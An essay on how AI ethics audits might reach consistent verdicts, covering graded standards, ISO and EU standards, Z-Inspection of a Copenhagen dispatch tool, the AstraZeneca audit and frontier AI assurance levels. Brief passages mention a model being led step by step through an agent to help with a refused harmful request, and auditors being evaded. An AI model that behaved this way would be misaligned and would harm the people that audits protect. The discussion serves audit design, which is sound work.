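Two assessors should find it much easier to agree on these grades than on whether a system is "fair". But the grades have odd consequences. Fairness in the specification also covers working conditions in the supply chain and environmental sustainability, and all three criteria count equally. A lender with no definition of fairness, no metrics and no analysis of its data could get a G for fairness in development and an A for the other two criteria if it had an exemplary supply chain and green data centres. Its loan tool would then earn a C for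 fairness, because the average is (6 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 2.

Even the arithmetic is open to interpretation. Assessors must round averages "to the next integer", which some will read as the nearest whole number and others as the next one up. An average of 1.3 is a B on the first reading and a C on the second. Problems like this are easy to fix once noticed. The Swiss Digital Trust Label's *Digital Trust Criteria* (2024), for example, requires auditing firms to use shared interpretation guidelines, and an expert group regularly revises the criteria.

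A deeper limitation is that the grade on the metrics indicator depends on whether a developer has metrics, documents them and involves the right people in choosing them, not on what the metrics show. A lender could measure a huge gap between men and women, publish it and get an A on that indicator. Hauschke and Hildebrandt present the specification as a description of a product, with no minimum level, and leave companies, users and governments to set their own minimums.

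### A loan tool, worked down to pass or fail

Somebody who wants a pass-or-fail verdict must therefore add a threshold and choose observables that depend on outcomes. For a tool that decides on loan applications, the result might look like this:

| Level | Content | Choice behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Fairness | Fairness matters enough to audit |
| Criterion | Women who would repay a loan are about as likely to get one as men who would repay | Compare people who would repay, not all applicants or people with the same score |
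| Indicator | Approval rate for women who would repay, divided by the rate for men who would repay | Use a ratio, and look at sex before other characteristics |
| Observable | That ratio, calculated from a year of trial loans | Trust trial loans more than the lender's ordinary records |
| Threshold | Pass if the lower end of the 90% confidence interval is at least 0.90 | Tolerate a gap of up to a tenth, and make the lender bear the burden of proof |

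The trial loans are needed because a lender's ordinary records do not show whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Suppose the lender makes small loans to a random sample of 2,000 men and 2,000 women, whatever their scores, and 1,600 of the men and 1,640 of the women repay. Among those who repaid, the tool would have approved 1,200 men (75%) and 1,148 women (70%). The ratio of the women's approval rate to the men's is 0.93, with a confidence interval from about 0.901 to 0.967, so the tool narrowly passes.

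Almost any two auditors with these records would reach that verdict, because they only have to check that the records are honest and do the arithmetic. The people who wrote the item have already made the ethical choices in the right-hand column. The AI Ethics Impact Group acknowledged that the "normative load runs through all four levels" of the scheme.

Repayment is also unusually easy to count. Carnegie Endowment (2024) compared AI with sectors that have more established standards and found that precise standards are difficult to write in practice for discrimination, invasion of privacy and other non-physical harms. An auditor checking whether a chatbot respects its users' autonomy would have no obvious equivalent of the trial loans.

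### What an AI certificate certifies

Sebastian Hallensleben, who led the VDE project, has described three ways for a standard to handle ethics. It can set explicit rules, such as ranking a child's life above an old person's. It can have assessors describe every system in the same terms, as with the grades from A to G. Or it can regulate only the process an organisation uses to make ethical decisions, for example by requiring an ethics board.

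The best-known certifiable standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, regulates the processes by which an organisation manages its work with AI. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023 as the first management system standard for AI. To get a certificate, an organisation must have an AI policy and objectives, assess and treat risks, and pass an assessment by an outside certification body. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those bodies. According to *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024), ISO/IEC 42001 mentions fairness repeatedly but leaves the ethical choices to the organisation. The organisation must also define and document its own requirements for data quality, and the standard sets no benchmark that the data must meet.

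Suppose one lender requires the ratio of women's to men's approval rates to be at least 0.95, and another accepts 0.70. Both can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 if they have documented their objectives, assessed the risks and followed their own procedures. Auditors may well agree about both certificates, but a woman comparing the two lenders would learn nothing from them about her chances of approval. The certificates are still useful to other auditors because an organisation must record where its data came from, how people labelled it and what biases it may contain. Laux and colleagues note that developers often do not publish their labelling instructions.

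IEEE, a professional association of engineers, runs an ethics certification called CertifAIEd for individual AI products and services. An assessor trained in IEEE's method profiles the system and its risks, uses the profile to select criteria for transparency, accountability, privacy and algorithmic bias, and examines the evidence that the system meets them. The certificate therefore covers the ethics of one system in use, which is closer to what most people would expect from an ethics audit. But selecting the criteria requires judgement, so two assessors who profile the same loan tool differently could apply different criteria to it.

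### Harmonised standards in the European Union

The European Union is making the most ambitious attempt at shared criteria. Its AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as tools for judging people's creditworthiness. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write detailed standards for meeting them. Once the EU's Official Journal lists one of these harmonised standards, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. Providers may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then show in some other way that they comply.

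This has taken longer than planned. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that the Official Journal had listed EN 18286:2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* describes it as the first harmonised standard for quality management of high-risk AI systems. Quality management again concerns how a provider organises its work, so auditors should not expect the standard to specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

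The EU has also postponed the requirements themselves. A new regulation gave providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as loan tools, 16 more months, until 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect. Until then, auditors in the EU will judge many high-risk systems without a complete set of official criteria.

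The EU has used harmonised standards for decades to make products safe, but *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that it had never before used them to attest that a product respects fundamental rights. Standards bodies also normally sell their documents, which conflicts with the idea that the public should be able to see what an auditor checked. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards.

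### The objection that committees have no mandate

A standards committee that sets the threshold for the loan tool decides how much inequality women must put up with, though voters did not elect it. Laux and colleagues call this a "hard normative question", the kind a committee answers whenever it endorses a particular interpretation of a concept like equality or fixes a trade-off between competing interests. They argue that standards bodies lack the political legitimacy to answer such questions, because technical experts run the process, industry has great influence over it and the public is largely absent.

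The membership of these groups supports this complaint. Nine of the 17 experts listed in the project group for VDE SPEC 90012 worked for BASF, Siemens or SAP, and the document's preface says the process "does not require the participation of all potential stakeholders". The Commission told CEN and CENELEC to include people with expertise in fundamental rights, but most of the experts consulted by the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2023 saw prohibitive barriers to civil society groups taking part, including the time required, the opacity of the process and the dominance of industry. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request to the Commission on 27 November 2026 for more openness in how the standards bodies work.

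Laux and colleagues expect committees to avoid most hard normative questions and look for an existing consensus instead. They base this partly on ISO 26000, a standard on the social responsibility of organisations. ISO's consumer policy committee wanted a standard against which auditors could certify companies. An advisory group with members from business, labour, environmental groups and the United Nations objected that ISO "does not have the authority or legitimacy to set social obligations". ISO settled for guidance that nobody can use for certification. Even then, the drafters fought over the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty does not excuse a failure to prevent serious harm. Some governments feared the wording might affect international law, and the final text mostly stayed within principles that states already accepted.

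ISO's 2021 report on bias in AI describes several fairness metrics but does not define fairness, citing its "highly socially and ethically contextual nature". A 2022 ISO standard on AI governance acknowledges that refusing someone a bank loan can harm them and advises that the use of AI should "not exacerbate" the harm, but does not explain how an auditor would tell whether it had. The German standards body DIN (2025) announced that its specification for police AI would only put existing ethical values into practice, not define new ones.

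If such caution leaves a harmonised standard vague about fairness, the developer of the loan tool decides what fairness means, and authorities will still presume that the tool complies. Laux and colleagues consider this just as illegitimate as letting the committee decide. It is also worse for comparability, since every developer can decide differently.

They propose "ethical disclosure by default" instead. A standard would specify a minimum set of tests, documents and public reports, such as bias tests, several fairness measures and an impact assessment, but would set no ethical thresholds. People with more legitimacy and more knowledge of the case, such as regulators, courts or the organisation using the system, would then decide what is acceptable. Those affected by the system could also request the results. The maker of the loan tool would have to publish the 75% and the 70%, and a financial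 regulator might decide whether the gap was too large.

Under this proposal, auditors could agree on whether the disclosures were complete and accurate without having to agree about fairness. But someone else would have to judge fairness, and regulators in two countries might draw opposite conclusions from the same figures. Everyone could at least see that the regulators had the same evidence and set different thresholds. The proposal also depends on local decision-makers having the time and skill to read the disclosures, and a small bank that buys a loan tool may have neither.

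Defenders of written criteria have a good reply to the objection about mandates. If a committee does not set the threshold, a developer or an individual auditor will, usually in private and with no better mandate. Women's groups and banks can challenge a published threshold of 0.90. This reply justifies writing the threshold down more than it justifies letting a standards committee choose it. A legislature could set the number after a public debate and leave the committee to specify how to measure it, which would answer most of the objection. But the AI Act covers many kinds of system, and legislators are reluctant to choose a threshold for each. Even the 52 members of the EU's expert group on AI, who spent nine months on ethics guidelines, could not agree on which uses to rule out altogether.

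### The objection that criteria invite box-ticking

Critics also fear that auditors with a list will check it and stop thinking. Lam and colleagues warn that if the legal requirements are too restrictive, the audit can turn into a "checklisting exercise" that fails to achieve the law's purpose. Companies can also study published criteria to find the least expensive way to satisfy them. And where several sets of criteria compete, companies can choose the auditor with the easiest set, so auditors who add demanding criteria lose business.

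For the 12 sub-criteria that require a justification, an auditor in a hurry can check only that the company has written one, while another can check whether it is convincing. Hurried auditors will agree with one another more often, so a study that measured only agreement would make the worse audits look better.

One reply is that auditors should verify evidence instead of just collecting it. A company that has to repeat its bias calculation while the auditor watches cannot pass just by submitting a well-written document. Revising the criteria regularly also helps, because companies have less time to learn how to game each version, but it makes verdicts from before and after a revision harder to compare.

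Box-ticking is mainly a problem with criteria about paperwork. A lender can write a fairness policy in an afternoon, but to satisfy the loan criterion it has to offer loans to more of the women who would repay them. An auditor who only checks whether the lender meets that criterion still learns something important. But criteria about outcomes need thresholds, and the doubts about committees are most serious when committees have to set them. A committee that wants to stay out of politics will tend to write criteria about policies and documentation, which are the easiest to satisfy on paper.

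## The case for judging each system in its context

Written criteria can cover only the problems their authors foresaw. People who favour judgement in context think the most important facts about an AI system are often ones no committee would have thought to ask about. They want auditors to share a way of reasoning instead of a list of requirements. Auditors would consult the same kinds of expert, ask the same questions about the people a system affects, and record the reasons for each conclusion so that later auditors could follow or challenge them.

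An AI tool in Copenhagen shows why judging each system in its context is attractive. The city's emergency medical service introduced the tool in autumn 2020 to monitor emergency calls and alert dispatchers to signs of cardiac arrest. Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, report that dispatchers had been missing about a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital, and that the chance of survival falls by roughly 10% for every minute without resuscitation. In a test on 108,607 recorded calls, the tool detected a larger share of the arrests than the dispatchers had, in a median of 44 seconds instead of 54. A standards committee might well have required such a tool to be faster and more sensitive than the staff it assists, and this tool would have met that requirement.

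In a randomised trial of 5,242 calls, however, dispatchers did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests when they saw the tool's alerts than when they did not (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*). A committee should probably now add a criterion that staff must perform better with a tool than without it, but the next tool may fail for a reason just as hard to predict. After assessing the dispatch tool, Zicari and colleagues concluded that writing fixed requirements into regulation is probably a mistake, because each system has its own strengths and problems.

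### Ethics-based auditing

Mökander and colleagues describe ethics-based auditing as "soft yet formal". It is soft because it covers conduct that the law leaves open, and formal because the organisation officially adopts and documents the process. The audit checks the organisation against its own principles, and it should also make developers and managers deliberate about the values they have built into a system.

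An auditor of a loan tool, for example, would ask why the lender chose its fairness measure, what alternatives it rejected and whom the tool's errors harm. If the lender had accepted a less accurate tool in return for more equal treatment, the auditor would make that trade-off explicit and press the lender for a justification it could defend in public.

Mökander and colleagues want auditors to examine a system's purpose, its code and its effects. Mökander and Maria Axente have also argued that audits of organisations and of technical systems complement each other. Auditing should continue once the system is in use, leave a record that others can trace, and lead to design changes and proportionate sanctions for unethical behaviour.

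Two auditors who followed this approach would ask similar questions but could still weigh the answers differently. Mökander and colleagues accept that choosing between conflicting interpretations of a principle "remains a normative question". They also want the auditor and the system's owner to work out the methods together, which could make the auditor too lenient. To counter this, they propose revoking the licences of both if the system fails, but that requires somebody to license them.

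### The AstraZeneca audit

Mökander and Floridi (2022) give the fullest account of such an audit in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*. They followed AstraZeneca for 12 months, observing internal meetings and meetings with the auditors, and interviewing 18 people. The company had published its principles in November 2020 and let each business area develop its own way of meeting them. In late 2021 an outside firm examined how the company governed AI and then looked closely at selected projects. The auditors read documents and interviewed staff, but did not test any models.

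The auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair. One auditor said the "really rich information" came from listening to the answers and following them up. Mökander and Floridi found the audit most fruitful when the auditors and the company's experts argued about how to measure a property of a particular model. Some employees were less impressed. "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" one said of the questions about assumptions and documentation.

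AstraZeneca had trouble even deciding what to audit. One manager insisted that the team had no AI projects, only large-scale analysis using long-established statistics. The company dealt with this by listing examples instead of relying on a definition. The scope included an automated test that assigned patients to different arms of a clinical trial, but not a statistical test in ordinary data analysis. Managers could use these examples to judge other systems by comparison.

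People in different parts of the company also meant different things by "risk". Research staff tended to think of harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of financial and contractual problems. An auditor who spoke only to research staff could easily have reported different risks from one who spoke only to commercial staff. Mökander and Floridi recommend using the same procedure everywhere to check compliance with rules, and adapting the open-ended questions about risk to each business area. That is reasonable, but only the compliance results would be easy to compare.

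The auditors also depended on AstraZeneca's business areas to choose projects, because the company had no complete inventory of its AI systems. They could not see how outside suppliers had trained the systems the company bought. The study shows that a large company can carry out an ethics-based audit, but it did not measure whether the company's AI became more ethical. AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctorate, through the university. Only one team carried out the audit, so there was no way to tell whether a second would have reached the same conclusions.

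### Z-Inspection, step by step

Z-Inspection, which Zicari and others began developing in late 2018, gives auditors a more detailed procedure. It builds on the ethics guidelines of the EU's expert group on AI, which contain four general principles and seven specific requirements. Mökander notes that assessors have used it in both healthcare and environmental monitoring. The Z-Inspection assessment of the Copenhagen tool is the most useful example here because Zicari and colleagues published their reasoning in detail.

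The first step is to check for conflicts of interest and assemble a team. About 30 people took part in the main phase, with expertise in ethics, law, medicine, social science and computing. The team excluded the start-up that had built the tool, but was not fully independent of the auditee. Zicari and colleagues call the work a self-assessment carried out jointly with the tool's owner, and Blomberg, who led the project at the emergency service, is a co-author of the paper.

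The team then wrote socio-technical scenarios, which describe who uses a system, in what setting and with what expectations. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), which applied Z-Inspection to a tool that predicts type 2 diabetes from genetic data, describes these scenarios as useful for revealing unforeseen risks. In Copenhagen, the scenarios brought out several facts that an accuracy test would miss. The caller is never the patient, who is unconscious. Each of the roughly 65 dispatchers handles only 10 to 20 cardiac arrests a year, and only about one in five of the tool's alerts is correct. A dispatcher therefore sees many false alarms and has few chances to learn when to trust the tool.

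Next, the experts described the ethical, technical and legal issues in their own words. They found so many that, left to themselves, they "would have discussed interminably". To bring the discussion to an end, each participant had to write the issues on a short form and match them to the EU principles and requirements. Some of the results were:

| Issue | Principle | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| It is unclear whether dispatchers may reject an alert | Respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
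| The training data may not cover enough languages, accents and voices | Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| The tool raises more false alarms than dispatchers do | Prevention of harm | Technical robustness and safety |
| Dispatchers cannot see what triggered an alert | Explicability | Transparency |
| The tool has no clear benefit | Prevention of harm | Societal and environmental well-being |

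The experts also looked for tensions, cases where pursuing one value gets in the way of another. They called a tension a "true dilemma" if any AI system for the same task would face it, a "dilemma in practice" if it came from this system's features, and a "false dilemma" if a known technical procedure would remove it. They classed eight of the nine tensions they found as true dilemmas.

At least one of those classifications is debatable. The team classed the conflict between fairness and accuracy as a true dilemma because the tool may be accurate on average but work badly for some minorities. But the team also recommended more varied training data, which could make the tool more accurate for those callers. Another panel might have called this a dilemma in practice and been less willing to accept it.

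To reach a consensus, the experts split into four working groups (ethics, machine learning, healthcare, and law and healthcare) so that no single view would influence everyone. A workshop then merged their results into one list of ten issues and nine tensions. Zicari and colleagues acknowledge that they "forced consensus" and lost some ethical nuance as a result. They made five preliminary recommendations without passing or failing the tool. The recommendations included explaining its alerts to dispatchers and checking whether it needed certification as a medical device.

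### Where the experts differed

The hardest question was whether dispatchers should be free to ignore an alert. If a dispatcher wrongly dismisses a correct alert, the patient is no better off than if the tool had missed the cardiac arrest. The tool detects a larger share of arrests than dispatchers do, so requiring them to follow it could save more lives. But under the EU guidelines, people should stay in control of important decisions, and about four in five alerts are false. If dispatchers had to obey every alert, they would send ambulances to people who did not need them and delay help for others. The team recorded both arguments and left the question open.

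It also left open whether the training data were biased. The data appeared to over-represent older men, which could make the tool less reliable for everyone else. But older men have the most cardiac arrests, so the experts questioned whether this was a bias.

The assessment even gives conflicting accounts of whether dispatchers helped to design the system. In one passage, they helped to design the alert in a series of workshops, and the experts wonder whether that made it too easy to ignore. In another, they "were not involved in the system design", which counts against the tool. These accounts point to opposite remedies, and the consensus workshop did not reconcile them. The published assessment also does not record who held which view or how the four groups' lists differed, so the final list may overstate how much the experts agreed.

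The first assessment had suggested explaining the alerts, because dispatchers who did not trust the tool may have ignored it. Seven months later, a group with many of the same members was more cautious. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) gives arguments for and against explanations. An explanation might let a dispatcher see that an alert rested on something sensible, such as the caller mentioning blue lips. But some experiments suggest that explanations do not make people more likely to follow a system and can make its mistakes harder to notice. The paper concludes that the value of explanations depends on the system, its users and its setting. An auditor relying on it would check whether explanations would help before asking the emergency service to add them.

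### Agreeing on cases without agreeing on reasons

The philosophical case for this approach begins with *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), in which Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended casuistry, an old method of moral reasoning. A casuist starts from a paradigm, a case so clear that almost everybody agrees about it, and examines how a harder case resembles it and differs from it. The further the harder case is from the paradigm, the more tentative the conclusion should be.

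An auditor can reach a fairly precise conclusion about a system without first defining fairness, by comparing it with a simpler case. Nobody would accept a smoke alarm that stayed silent whenever the people in the house spoke a foreign language. The Copenhagen tool has a similar flaw, since it missed more cardiac arrests when callers did not speak Danish. But a dispatcher is also listening and may speak the caller's language, so the flaw is less serious than the smoke alarm's, provided the dispatcher does not take the lack of an alert as reassurance.

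Jonsen and Toulmin's main evidence came from a US national commission that advised on the ethics of research on human subjects in the 1970s. Jonsen was one of its eleven members and Toulmin was a consultant to it. They recalled that the members, who had very different religious and professional backgrounds, largely agreed about which kinds of research were acceptable but gave conflicting reasons once they discussed principles.

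This account comes from two insiders, and the commission also agreed on three principles, which it published in the Belmont Report: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The bigger problem for auditors is that the commission was a single group whose members talked to one another for years. Its experience suggests that people on one panel can agree about cases, but it doesn't show that a second commission, working separately, would have made the same recommendations.

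The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called agreements of this kind "incompletely theorized" in a 1995 article with that title. People accept an outcome, and perhaps a modest reason for it, without settling the deeper theory. Sunstein saw this as a strength of the law, because judges who disagree about fundamental questions can still decide cases together. He also described the opposite, where people agree on an abstraction such as equality but not on what it requires. The AI ethics guidelines that Jobin and colleagues surveyed are mostly agreements of this second kind, whereas supporters of judgement in context want to start with agreement on outcomes.

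But an agreement without shared reasons can break down in the next case. A philosopher and a doctor might both want dispatchers warned that the tool is unreliable in foreign-language calls, the philosopher out of respect for the callers and the doctor to save lives. If a trial showed that the warnings slowed dispatchers down and led to more deaths overall, the doctor would drop them, but the philosopher might not. Sunstein himself accepted that people can agree on an unjust outcome and sometimes need a deeper theory to see that it is unjust.

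Henry Richardson's *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990) offers a way to turn a judgement about a case into a norm others can use. Richardson thought that people can rarely deduce an answer from a general norm, and that weighing norms by intuition leaves the reasoning obscure. He proposed making the norm more specific by adding who must do what, when and how. "Do not disadvantage a group without good reason" might become "when callers speak a language the tool was not trained on, dispatchers must know not to rely on the absence of an alert". The narrower norm has to remain a version of the original and fit with the other norms people accept. These requirements rule out many specifications, but two panels could still write different ones that both meet them.

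### How a precedent would carry a verdict to the next case

Precedents could give separate panels the common starting point they lack. Suppose a panel fails the Copenhagen tool because it misses more cardiac arrests among foreign-language callers and because nobody has told the dispatchers about this. The panel accepts that the tool is faster than the dispatchers on average but does not think this outweighs the problems. It publishes its verdict and reasons, and auditors elsewhere use them to judge other alerts.

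- A stroke alert has the same two problems and is slower than the dispatchers. There is at least as much against it and less in its favour, so an auditor who follows the precedent must fail it.
- Another alert warns the dispatcher whenever it detects a foreign language. One of the reasons for failing the first tool is gone, so the auditor can justify a different verdict.
- A third alert has both problems, but in a trial it helped dispatchers recognise many more arrests. The first panel did not have to weigh a benefit like that, so the precedent does not settle the case. The auditor must decide, and the decision becomes a new precedent.

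To state the rule behind the stroke verdict formally, let F₁ and P₁ be the reasons for failing and for passing the first system, and let F₂ and P₂ be the corresponding reasons for the second. If the panel failed the first system, a later auditor must fail the second whenever F₁ ⊆ F₂ and P₂ ⊆ P₁, meaning that every reason against the first also counts against the second, and the second has nothing in its favour that the first lacked. This assumes that each reason is equally strong in both cases. If there is any new reason in favour of the second system, the rule does not decide the verdict.

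Precedents only work if auditors publish them. AstraZeneca's audit was for the company's own decision-makers, and even the name of the audit firm is confidential, so no other auditor can follow its judgements. Z-Inspection is in a better position. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* reports that it was useful to write up the team's meetings in a fixed structure, which would make cases easier to compare. The Copenhagen tool has already become a reference case of sorts, since *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* uses it as its first example. But Z-Inspection would have to add a clear ruling to its recommendations before anyone could treat its assessments as precedents.

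Auditors would also need to agree on which facts are relevant, because the maxim of treating like cases alike does not specify them. The supplier of the stroke alert could argue that strokes are too different from cardiac arrests for the precedent to apply. In a court system, a higher court can eventually settle such an argument, but AI auditors have no equivalent. A company that pays its own auditor also has an incentive to look for the most lenient precedent. Casuistry got its bad reputation in much the same way. In the 1650s, Blaise Pascal ridiculed casuists who could find a respectable authority to excuse almost anything.

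### The capability critique

Ratti and Graves think that audits based on principles give too little guidance. A company and its auditor may understand a principle such as autonomy or explainability differently, and even if they agree on what it means, it is unclear what part of an algorithm would be evidence that the algorithm respects it.

They would ask instead which "conversion factors" people need to benefit from a tool, such as the cycle paths in their bicycle example, personal abilities and social norms. They also discuss an American algorithm that rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. The algorithm used past spending on healthcare as a sign of need, which works only for people who can get healthcare. The auditor's task is to find assumptions like this in the data and the design.

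For internal audits, Ratti and Graves propose a four-step procedure. Developers document how they built the tool, and software flags the passages that relate to conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists then compare those passages with research on what users need and discuss possible changes with the developers. For a tool that chooses which diabetes patients will receive healthy meals, they might find that the developers had assumed everyone owns a freezer and a microwave. They might also find that the developers had left out scanned records, which contain more errors but may come from poorer areas.

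The same question is useful for auditing the Copenhagen tool. To benefit from it, a patient needs a bystander who speaks Danish and is close by. Zicari and colleagues heard in a workshop that the tool missed more cardiac arrests when the caller was in another room or still driving to the patient. Their final list of ten issues covers language but not distance. An auditor looking for conversion factors would have been less likely to leave distance out.

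Defenders of principles can reply that an organisation can settle how it interprets them before the audit. AstraZeneca did this with a compliance document that broke each principle into more practical statements. But one of these, that the company treats people "fairly and equitably", is hardly more precise than the principle of fairness, which lends some support to Ratti and Graves's objection.

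Another objection, which Ratti and Graves raise themselves, is that capabilities are just as vague as principles. They answer that conversion factors make their approach concrete. This answer is more convincing for finding problems than for reaching a verdict, because an auditor who learns that a tool works badly for distant callers must still decide whether this is acceptable. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whose version of the approach they use, allows no trade-offs between central capabilities, but a dispatch centre with limited ambulances must make trade-offs between patients. Ratti and Graves concede that principles still have a role, especially as a basis for law.

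### Whether a second panel would agree

Deliberation can unite a panel while moving it further from other panels. In 2005 Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie brought together small groups of citizens in two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. After the discussion, people agreed more with others in their group, but the gap between the two cities' views had grown. An audit panel that deliberately mixes experts should be less prone to this than a group of like-minded citizens. Still, consensus within one panel is weak evidence that another would reach the same conclusion.

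Auditors could test whether this method is reliable by giving the same system to two panels and comparing their findings before the panels talk to each other. Z-Inspection came close with its four working groups, but each had different expertise, so their lists would probably have differed even if the method were perfectly reliable. Two panels with a similar mix of expertise would be a fairer test. If the panels disagreed, readers could tell from their written reasons, but not from scores alone, whether they had noticed different facts or weighed the same facts differently.

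A second panel would make an already slow process more expensive. The AstraZeneca audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, or three to four people working full time, even though it was fairly light and included no technical tests. Before that, the company had spent six months writing its principles and another year introducing them. In Copenhagen, the tool was already in use when Zicari and colleagues published their assessment, and they had not yet verified the claims about it. Mökander and colleagues warn that the cost of audits could fall most heavily on small companies.

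One solution is to reserve panels for the systems that need them most. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) praises Z-Inspection for its "resistance to simplifications" and suggests using it to prepare for the more administrative work of complying with the law. AstraZeneca sorts its systems into low, medium and high risk, partly by how far they make decisions without human judgement. But someone has to sort each system before a panel has looked at it. On paper, the Copenhagen tool leaves every decision to the dispatcher, and it took a panel to ask whether dispatchers could exercise that judgement when they had no way to tell a good alert from a bad one.

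## The case for checking developers' claims instead of judging their ethics

With both written criteria and expert panels, somebody has to decide what fairness or respect for users requires. In a third approach, the developer states what it has done or will do, and the auditor only checks whether that is true. Auditors who disagree about the ethics of a system can still agree on the answer. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about whether COMPAS was fair, but not about how often people with higher-risk scores reoffended. If Northpointe had claimed only that figure, an auditor on either side could have confirmed it.

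Checking claims also avoids the question of whose ethics the auditor should apply. A developer can hardly object to being held to a promise it chose to make, and the auditor doesn't have to show that it was the right promise. People who argue that the developer should have promised more will at least know whether it kept the promise it made.

### Verifiable claims

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) developed the idea of checking developers' claims in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, after a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. More than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether the organisations followed them. The report calls a claim verifiable if it is falsifiable and people can use evidence and arguments to assess how likely it is to be true, even if they cannot prove it.

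Some of the report's examples fit this definition better than others. An auditor could check "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" against a company's logs, but to check whether a company acts "in a way that aligns with society's interests", the auditor would first have to decide what those interests are. The approach therefore works only if developers make precise claims. Brundage and colleagues note that a more specific code of ethics earns trust better because it is easier to falsify. They think codes are useful mainly because outsiders can then judge a developer by "criteria that a developer concedes are appropriate".

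For broader claims, they recommend a method from nuclear and aviation safety called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot keeps conversations private. It might break this into three narrower claims: only named staff can open a conversation, the company deletes every conversation after 30 days, and it never trains models on them. The evidence is the access logs, deletion records and training data. The developer must also argue that the three narrower claims together are enough to keep conversations private. Two auditors could agree about all the records and still disagree about that argument, but they would know where they differed.

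The 2020 report also argues that claims others can check reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. A developer that suspects its rivals of cutting corners has a reason to do the same, and evidence that they are keeping their word weakens that reason. The report warns, however, that verification is not enough, because a developer's trustworthiness depends partly on the values it espouses.

By May 2025, 12 companies had made more detailed promises in safety frameworks, which are policies for keeping catastrophic risks, such as AI help with biological weapons, at an acceptable level. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the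 risk.

Even a compliance review involves some interpretation. The reviewer can use the framework as written, turn it into a list of controls and check for each one, or rate how mature each of the company's processes is. If a framework promises to "monitor for misuse", one reviewer using the original text might accept a weekly check, while another might turn the promise into a control that requires staff on duty at all hours. Reviewers who want comparable results need to agree on how to interpret the framework before they start.

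### Verifying claims, then evaluating practice

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, combines the two questions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and then evaluate its systems and practices against its own safety and security policies, the regulations that apply to it, and the best practice in the industry. Auditors would do this for four categories of risk:

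- Intentional misuse, such as criminals using a system for cyberattacks or fraud.
- Unintended behaviour, such as a system permanently deleting critical files.
- Information security, including theft of the model or of users' data.
- Emergent social phenomena, which are harms that arise from how people and AI systems interact, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement to self-harm.

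The 2020 report concentrated on safety, security, fairness and privacy. The 2026 paper leaves fairness out of its four categories and also omits structural effects such as economic upheaval. This makes agreement easier, because competent people hold incompatible definitions of fairness, while hardly anyone defends stealing a model. Some of the agreement expected from checking claims would therefore come from this choice of subject, not from the method.

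A true claim can also mislead. A developer might truthfully claim that its main chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks while giving selected partners a preview version that does help. The claim could become false the day after the audit if the developer connects the chatbot to a new tool or loosens a filter. Components that are safe alone may also be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation might help with it in small steps as part of an automated agent. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for wrong conclusions about the whole drawn from a part. To avoid them, auditors would examine the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance together. For example, if a company cannot account for some of its computing power, it may have used that power for a model the auditors have never seen.

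Brundage argues in *The Launch of AVERI* that people can support such audits whether they see AI as a normal technology or as an unusually dangerous one, because neither view is a reason to let companies audit themselves. He co-founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes these audits, so he has a stake in the argument, but it is plausible. People with different values could therefore agree to hold audits, though they might still disagree about what an auditor should accept.

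### The four AI Assurance Levels

Auditors can put very different amounts of work into checking the same claim. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every report to state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes how confident readers can be in the audit's conclusions, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

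| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Most of what the company states about itself, including how it trained the system | Feasible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the internals of key systems, samples of training logs, records of computing use and release decisions, interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
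| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, training data and relevant internal communications, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, inspections of hardware and several independent audit teams | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks or broken well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

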